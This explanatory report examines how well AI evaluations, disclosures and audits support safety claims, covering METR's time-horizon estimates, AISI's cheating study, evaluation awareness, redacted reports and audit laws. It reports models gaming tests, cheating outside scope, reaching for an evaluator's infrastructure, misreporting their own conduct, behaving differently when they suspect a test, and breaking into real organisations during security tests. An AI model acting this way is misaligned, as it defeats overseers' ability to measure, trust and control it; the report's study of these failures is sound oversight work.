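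Testers often repeat the same task, so a test can contain far fewer independent observations than runs. In Alt, each model ran each task ten times in each setting, with every object in the same place, so the ten runs differed only because of randomness in the model's answers. Alt therefore based its uncertainty estimates on eleven tasks rather than 11,480 runs. As a result, the 33-point rise from chat to robot control has a 95 percent range of 22 to 43 points. The same correction can greatly weaken the evidence from a test without a failure. Suppose 300 such runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times, and each task always turns out the same way. The test then contains only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

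Failures in real use also come in groups. A single fault, the outdated income table at the benefits agency, caused 212 wrong refusals. An average failure rate does not show this grouping, since a system can run perfectly for months and then fail hundreds of people in a week.

Test runs may also differ from real use. Imagine that 2 percent of the city's residents write to the subsidy assistant in Polish, and that it gets half of their questions wrong. Those mistakes alone produce an overall failure rate of 1 percent. If all the test questions are in English, staff could ask three million of them without seeing one of these failures. The formula would make the assistant look more reliable with each correct answer, even though the true failure rate would still be at least 1 percent. Attackers are an extreme case of the same problem, because they look for an approach that works and then use it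 repeatedly.

Developers can also spoil a good sample by using it to fix the system. If they correct every failure and rerun the same 300 questions until the system passes them all, they have shown only that it can answer those 300. They need new questions to estimate how it will do on others.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success, which can matter more than the number of runs. METR (2026), the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, faced this decision in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

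GPT-5.6 Sol often got credit by breaking a task's rules or exploiting faults in the test, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the rule-breaking runs | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
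| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimates run from about a day and a half of human work to almost seven weeks. None of the three treatments is clearly right. If METR counts rule-breaking as failure, it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If METR counts it as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the rule-breaking runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

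METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on the developer's own figures much more than an outside evaluation should. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

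Time horizons are uncertain even when nobody breaks the rules. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that AI has almost as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the effect of uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of horizons barely changed, but a consistent error in the human times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The method thus gives much better evidence that models in general are improving quickly than that a particular model is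 below a safety threshold.

It is also unclear how far results on tasks that a computer can mark apply to other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In one of the update's longer, more open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

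### How often models break the rules

METR's difficulty extends to other models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models took cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment without leaving a stated scope. They were not prompted to cheat, which AISI defines as going outside that scope or doing something the rules prohibit, with or without intent to deceive.

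All five models tried to cheat: Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and GPT-5.4 in 14.1 percent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, which tried in 67 out of 475. Even if those runs were independent, chance alone would give a range of about 11 to 18 percent. The other two OpenAI models fall within that range, so the order of the three may be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

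To find the attempts, AISI used another language model as a monitor, which read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and marked any rule-breaking. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked how many known cases it missed. Because it may still miss some, AISI treats the rates as minimums. Staff also read transcripts before AISI publishes any result about a model's capabilities. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but its records would not show cheating that both the monitor and the staff missed.

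The models' own accounts were unreliable. When AISI asked them about their behavior, they did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of the cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action in 40 percent. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

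Such behavior can also cause harm outside the test. AISI staff once misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test used an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

Some benchmarks are affected much more heavily. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks. They found evidence of shortcuts in 67 percent of the transcripts from a science benchmark and in about the same share of tasks in AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They include shortcuts that the rules allow, such as submitting a solution that is already public, so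 their rates are not comparable with AISI's. A score obtained this way doesn't measure the ability to solve the problem, even if the model hasn't misbehaved.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the result will be too reassuring. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

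Models can recognize many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models both test transcripts and real conversations and asked them to identify the tests. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These figures depend somewhat on the method. For example, the choice of AI model that wrote the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed. Models may also recognize fewer tests when they aren't asked to look for them.

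A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes the model's behavior. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert misbehavior increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they added such reasoning. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's awareness themselves. Anthropic has found signs of this recognition inside its models on about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations.

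Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 downloadable models, most of them fairly small. Of these, 24 recognized tests better than chance, but the best scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that earlier research found for people. The researchers then gave 35 of the models harmful requests with four kinds of added framing, and compliance changed by a statistically significant amount in only 21 of the 140 comparisons. Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance by 5.8 percentage points on average, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer reduced it by 4.8 points. If models simply behaved better when they expected a test, these two messages should have had opposite effects.

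*SayDo* also doesn't settle whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but it may instead have become suspicious mainly when a hazard was obvious, and obvious hazards are easier to avoid. In one run it wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

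Averaging more runs does not show whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with an example. One model behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test and badly whenever it looks like real use. Another behaves well half the time in both. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of both kinds of situation, both models score 50 percent, although the first always misbehaves in real use. Testers can tell them apart only by comparing their behavior in the two kinds of situation. The difference could make a safety claim false. If a model deceives its users in 5 percent of test runs, a developer might claim that the real rate is below 10 percent. But if the model's recognition of tests lowers the rate in tests by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 percent.

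This makes good results hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, may already misbehave much less. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is very hard or impossible. Its results, as quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, were 48.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but a model that had learned to recognize the test would get the same score.

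### What the replies can fix

Defenders of testing have answers to these problems, though each answer deals with only some of them.

**Reading transcripts** catches successes that came from exploiting the test. OpenAI's guidance cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed such successes. Transcripts can also provide evidence about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not sandbagging. Reading transcripts works less well when a model writes down little of its reasoning, and it cannot reveal failures in untested situations. It also takes time, which AISI warns evaluators may lack when they are under pressure to keep up with rapid releases.

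**Better test design** improves construct validity. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define precisely the property they want to measure and choose tasks that represent the full range of possible tasks, for example by random sampling, which only 17 percent of the benchmarks used. They also advise testing separately for side skills, such as following a strict answer format. Alt put one or two ordinary jobs before each hazardous task because models in early versions often suspected a test when the hazard came immediately. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* recommends finding out why models fail a task before treating the failure as a lack of ability. But Shao and colleagues point out that a more realistic test also gives an agent more possible shortcuts, because it includes more files, tools and feedback.

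OpenAI's guidance, published on May 29, 2026, covers mismatches between tests and the claims made from them. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to say which of three claims they are testing, because each requires a different harness, meaning the instructions, tools and memory around the model.

- To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together.
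- To compare systems, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them, and use either one harness or a fixed set.
- To show that safeguards work, they should attack them with the resources of the attacker they have in mind.

Evaluators should also report how they checked for shortcuts, refusals that hide an ability, answers the model had already seen, broken tasks, and sandbagging. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which appeared four weeks later, shows why this is useful. A reader who saw only the result of "11.3 hours" would not have known how much it depended on one scoring decision. But the guidance explicitly leaves open how to test claims about tendencies, the claims that evaluation awareness threatens most. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense because customers use Codex, but it gives OpenAI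 some influence over the conditions under which its own model is tested.

**Monitoring after release** can find rare failures and unexpected kinds of use. If a system is used a billion times a day and fails once in a million uses, it will fail about 1,000 times on the first day, and a monitor that detects only 1 percent of those failures will still flag about ten. Evaluation awareness also matters less, because the situations are real. But people may already have been harmed by the time anyone sees a failure, so monitoring cannot replace earlier tests for harms that must never happen. The monitor may also be broken or badly designed. Srivastava therefore proposes that someone independent test it, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED as a whole leads to better decisions.

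Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that audits end in a restricted claim instead of a score, so that people don't conclude more than a test supports. Auditors can still claim that a model can do something, since a model that really solves a problem in a test can solve it whether or not it recognized the test. Claims about how often a model does something become weaker. Auditors may have to drop the claim that a model rarely deceives people if there is evidence that it hides deception during tests.

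The city could report that the March version of its assistant gave no dangerous advice when answering 300 different English questions, which staff had drawn at random from last winter's files. It could add that this result supports a rate of dangerous advice below 1 percent for questions of that kind. The report would contain no evidence about residents who write in Polish, but it would show that the test covered only English. The city could then test the assistant in Polish or send those residents to an officer.

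## Do documents and audits show outsiders what they need to know?

A careful claim, such as the one about 300 random questions in English, helps outsiders only if the city publishes the details that limit it. For most AI products, people outside the company depend on what it chooses to disclose and on what an auditor finds and is allowed to report. Company disclosures and audit reports both leave out facts that outsiders need. Some of these omissions protect real secrets, but many do not.

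### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, measures how much AI developers reveal about their work. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses the computing power it used for training, whether outsiders could rerun its safety tests, and whether it publishes a change log. The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

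The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025. The researchers added new topics and set stricter requirements for several old ones, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, none of which scored above 32. Without them the average would be about 49, and the fall would be about 9 points instead of 17. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The researchers therefore gathered the information on six companies themselves, partly with an AI agent, and may have missed things that company staff would have pointed out.

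Some of the decline is real, however, rather than a result of stricter scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not show that the company's statements are true or that its models are safe.

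The latest edition on Stanford's page is from December 2025, so its scores predate California's SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish some of this information.

Safety frameworks, the policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, have similar gaps. Researchers scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies and analyzes risks, what it does about them, and who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

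Holding AI companies to the standards of industries with decades of practice is a little unfair, but a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

Vague wording was a bigger problem than the low scores suggest. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, judge whether that would be enough, or check afterwards whether the company had done it. A journalist could check a more specific promise, such as one to have outside testers spend 200 hours attacking the filter before release and to publish how many attacks succeeded.

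### Three model reports and a checklist

A company's report on a new model should let an expert judge the company's tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write. They looked only at benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They chose these three reports, which predate STREAM, for being among the most detailed of spring 2025.

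For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. Individual tests did worse than these totals suggest. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, while Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19 for theirs.

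All the companies made the same three omissions. None gave an example question, which makes some results almost impossible to interpret. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and a reader cannot tell whether these required a model to recall facts or to plan a difficult procedure. The companies also did not fully describe how they had tried to get the best performance out of the model, so a low score could mean that the testers did not try hard enough. And none said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about the danger, so a company could describe almost any score as reassuring.

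Smaller omissions can mislead too. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It had used an easier version of the test, in which each question had only one correct answer. When SecureBio, which made the test, later ran its recommended version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but readers could not have known that the choice might hide an improvement.

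Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but left out human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of one test. Even so, readers learn more from being told that a model is as good as experts than that it is somewhat better than the last Gemini.

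These three reports are now more than a year and a half old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their comparison still shows which gaps are easy to close. A company can copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from a benchmark's original paper. It can also publish one sample question with the pathogen's name blacked out.

Other details could help an attacker or a competitor. STREAM lets the company give these in full to an independent third party, which then confirms publicly that the company followed good practice. Readers have to trust the third party, so it matters who that is and what it is allowed to say.

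### New York City's missing audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 45/50, or 0.9. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

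Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the audits of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The roughly 95 percent of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true.

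The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have decided that the law did not apply to its tool, in which case the public would see mostly the good results.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied heavily on complaints, but received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

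The two reports identify different faults. The department could have found more with the information already online, so part of the problem was weak enforcement. But the comptroller's cases were only "potential" because even a careful reader cannot tell from websites whether a tool falls under the law. It would help if the city required every large employer to state which screening software it uses and, if it has posted no audit, why it thinks it needs none. An inspector could then disprove a false statement.

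### What METR saw and what it could publish

Unlike the students in New York, auditors of frontier developers often see a great deal but can publish only some of it.

In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, the evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. OpenAI also had to approve METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol. There is a fair security reason for review, since an evaluator could unintentionally reveal how to get past a safeguard. But a company doesn't need power over the whole report to prevent that. A right to remove specific secrets would be enough, and it would give evaluators less reason to soften their criticism in advance.

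Anthropic's arrangements have varied. For the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. METR disclosed all this, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

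The following month Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing the information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

METR's first large assessment under closer access, published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it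 had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can see that METR's estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. But readers cannot see much of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

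This reason for redacting combines a commercial interest with a safety argument. Anthropic would lose money if competitors copied its methods, and the public might be less safe if every developer sped up. An outsider cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction, or whether the passage would have helped anyone. METR could at least say that Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. This is much better than saying nothing, but readers learn only where evidence is missing and cannot assess it themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

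METR disclosed other limits. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its own future access to companies. Lorica points out that METR never had unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

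Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. This is arguably worse than the redactions, because METR at least read the redacted evidence, while nobody outside the company learned how the computing power was divided.

Redactions can be a good sign, because they show readers that something has been left out. In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labeled as protecting intellectual property. METR assessed the redactions' scope and stated reasons, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

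A report with no redactions can still rely on evidence that it doesn't publish. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

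Despite these limits, confidential access led to a conclusion that the public could not have reached alone. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged the danger from automated research to be low. METR examined a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

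### Parliament asks for the evidence

The dispute over the November redactions soon reached the British Parliament. On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

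Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title. He recognized the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not prevent sharing it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's distinction is a good one because Anthropic's stated fear, that other developers will use the information, is a strong objection to publishing it but a weaker one to letting a few named people read it in a locked room. The company could reasonably reply that committees sometimes leak and that most members of Parliament could not interpret estimates of algorithmic progress. A secure reading room and technical advisers would largely address these concerns.

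In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The refusal shows how much outside scrutiny still depends on a company's consent.

### Enron, Wirecard and Boeing

People who distrust audits that the client pays for often mention Enron and Wirecard, but the two audits failed for different reasons.

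Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Its accountants worked inside Enron's offices and saw a great deal, but until Enron collapsed in 2001, they approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships. Deeper access would probably not have helped much, because Andersen had strong reasons not to upset a valuable client.

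Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. For several years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the cash directly with the bank said to hold it. The fact that Wirecard paid EY cannot fully explain this failure, because Wirecard also paid KPMG for the special audit that helped expose Wirecard. KPMG had specific allegations to investigate and no long relationship to protect, and it reported publicly that it could not verify key revenue.

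METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so Enron is a poor comparison for its work. Wirecard is a closer comparison. An evaluator that receives most of its benchmark scores from the developer should rerun some of the benchmarks or trace the scores to the original records, even if the developer seems honest.

The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. They knew the aircraft far better than the agency's own staff, but Boeing paid and managed them. During development, Boeing increased how far the new flight-control subsystem could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key officials did not learn of the change while they were certifying the aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Delegation failed because the agency depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed. The vendor that assesses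 its own benefits assistant under the EU's AI Act is in a similar position to Boeing's employees, and so are the internal teams that the White House accord requires.

### When paid testing works

Other industries show that outside testing can work even though somebody has to pay for it. The best evidence is an experiment in Gujarat, India, that Brundage and colleagues cite in their proposal for independence rules. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particles, when 59 percent did.

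The researchers and the state regulator changed the audit rules for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show whether the payment or the repeat measurements mattered more. It does show that a change of rules can make an almost useless auditing profession quite reliable.

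Auditing can sometimes work even when the client pays for it. *Kosher* (Lytton, 2013) describes how American food companies pay private agencies to certify that their products meet Jewish dietary law. The agencies rely on one another's certifications of ingredients, so each has a reason to watch the others, and observant customers notice and publicize mistakes. An agency that approves a non-kosher product can quickly lose its reputation.

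The evidence from toys is weaker. A 2008 law requires American makers of children's products to pay accredited laboratories to test them. Toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal 2008 to 31 in fiscal 2013, but the same law tightened the limits on lead, so the drop cannot be attributed to testing alone.

Frontier AI has few of these advantages. One laboratory can measure the lead in a toy by an agreed method, and a second can repeat the measurement. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, depended heavily on how METR scored rule-breaking. Customers also can't easily notice a bad AI audit. Assessors paid by the companies they assess are therefore more trustworthy on narrow facts, such as whether a filter runs on every server, than on broad judgments about whether a company's models are safe.

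### What to publish and what to show in confidence

If a comparable company has already published a fact without obvious harm, others need a good reason to withhold it. This rule is imperfect because a detail that is harmless for a weak model may be dangerous for a strong one. IBM's 95 points do not prove that OpenAI could safely disclose everything IBM does. But the rule works well for descriptions of how models were tested, since the three STREAM reports came from direct competitors and each contained useful details that the others left out.

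| What outsiders lack | What a company could publish | What needs confidential access |
|---|---|---|
| How good the dangerous-capability tests are | Number of questions, experts' scores, one censored example, results that would have changed the conclusion | The full questions and the methods for getting the best out of the model |
| Whether a test score reflects memory | How far training data and test questions overlap | The training data, so that someone can check the figure |
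| Whether an audit law applies | Which tools the organization uses and why it thinks they are exempt | Records of how staff actually use the tools |
| Whether safeguards work | Which products they cover and how often outside attacks succeeded | The attacks that succeeded and the filter's settings |
| How fast AI is improving AI | The estimate, its range and the main reasons for doubt | Internal forecasts, unreleased models' scores and research methods |
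| How far to trust the auditor | Who paid, who could edit or veto the report, and which checks the company refused or dropped | Usually nothing |

Companies can least justify withholding the terms of an audit. Disclosing that the developer could veto the report, or had dropped one of the planned checks, would not help an attacker or a competitor. METR already publishes much of this information, and laws that require audits should make every auditor publish it.

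When evidence must stay secret, more than one independent group should be able to see it. Public confidence in the claim that Anthropic is moving twice as fast depends heavily on the judgment of one nonprofit, METR, which needs the company's goodwill to get access again. A second reader, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee with technical advisers, could report whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion without revealing that evidence.

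## Do findings lead to corrections and compensation?

If a parliamentary committee read the redacted evidence and agreed with METR, Anthropic would not have to change anything. A finding protects future users only if someone repairs the system, and people who have already suffered a loss also need a payment or a reversed decision. Few claims against AI companies have led to either, so the best evidence on compensation comes from older failures at benefits agencies.

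### What companies do with outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, examines whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders find. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings that came from testing, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that developers' own safety frameworks treat as a possible hazard. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk beforehand, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

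For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific response proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on who could use it. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no such response. The researchers could document some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

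Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of serious warnings counted as having no response, because that count includes any fault a company fixed without crediting the evaluator. A company might keep quiet because describing the repair could help attackers who still have an older version or, less defensibly, because a claimant could quote the admission in court. Other faults may have disappeared when the company replaced the model for unrelated reasons. The share of these findings that led to some action could therefore be anywhere from 14 percent, if the companies did nothing about the 154 counted as having no response, to 100 percent, if they quietly dealt with them all.

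The study is better evidence about assurance than about repair. Outsiders can't check a repair they have never heard of, so for 154 serious findings they have no good basis for believing that the danger is gone. Their basis is only somewhat better for the other 25, since a company can announce a safeguard that does not work.

A short public entry for each finding would answer most of this question. It would give the model version, the date the company received the finding, whether the company accepted it, what staff changed and when, and the results when the evaluator tested the new version. The evaluator should use new questions as well as the original ones. A company that disagrees with a finding could give its reasons in the entry. The entry could omit details that would help an attacker.

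For decades, the US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated plane crashes and recommended changes, though it can't order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation it receives within 90 days. The board then publicly grades the answer, and anyone can look up which recommendations are still open. AI has no equivalent, though some of the groundwork exists. The AI Incident Database (2026), for example, has a separate numbered entry for each of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and a register of repairs could use the same numbers.

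### The break-ins during security tests

Those three incidents are among the cases in 2026 when AI models got into real organizations' systems while developers and evaluators were testing the models' hacking abilities. The organizations that ran the tests published long accounts of what they did next, so the record is unusually full.

Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion in July. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and announced that an AI agent was responsible, but did not yet know whose model it was using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own and that its security team had also noticed unusual activity.

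That disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began on July 23, identified three incidents by the next day, notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published on July 30. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the incidents before it contacted them.

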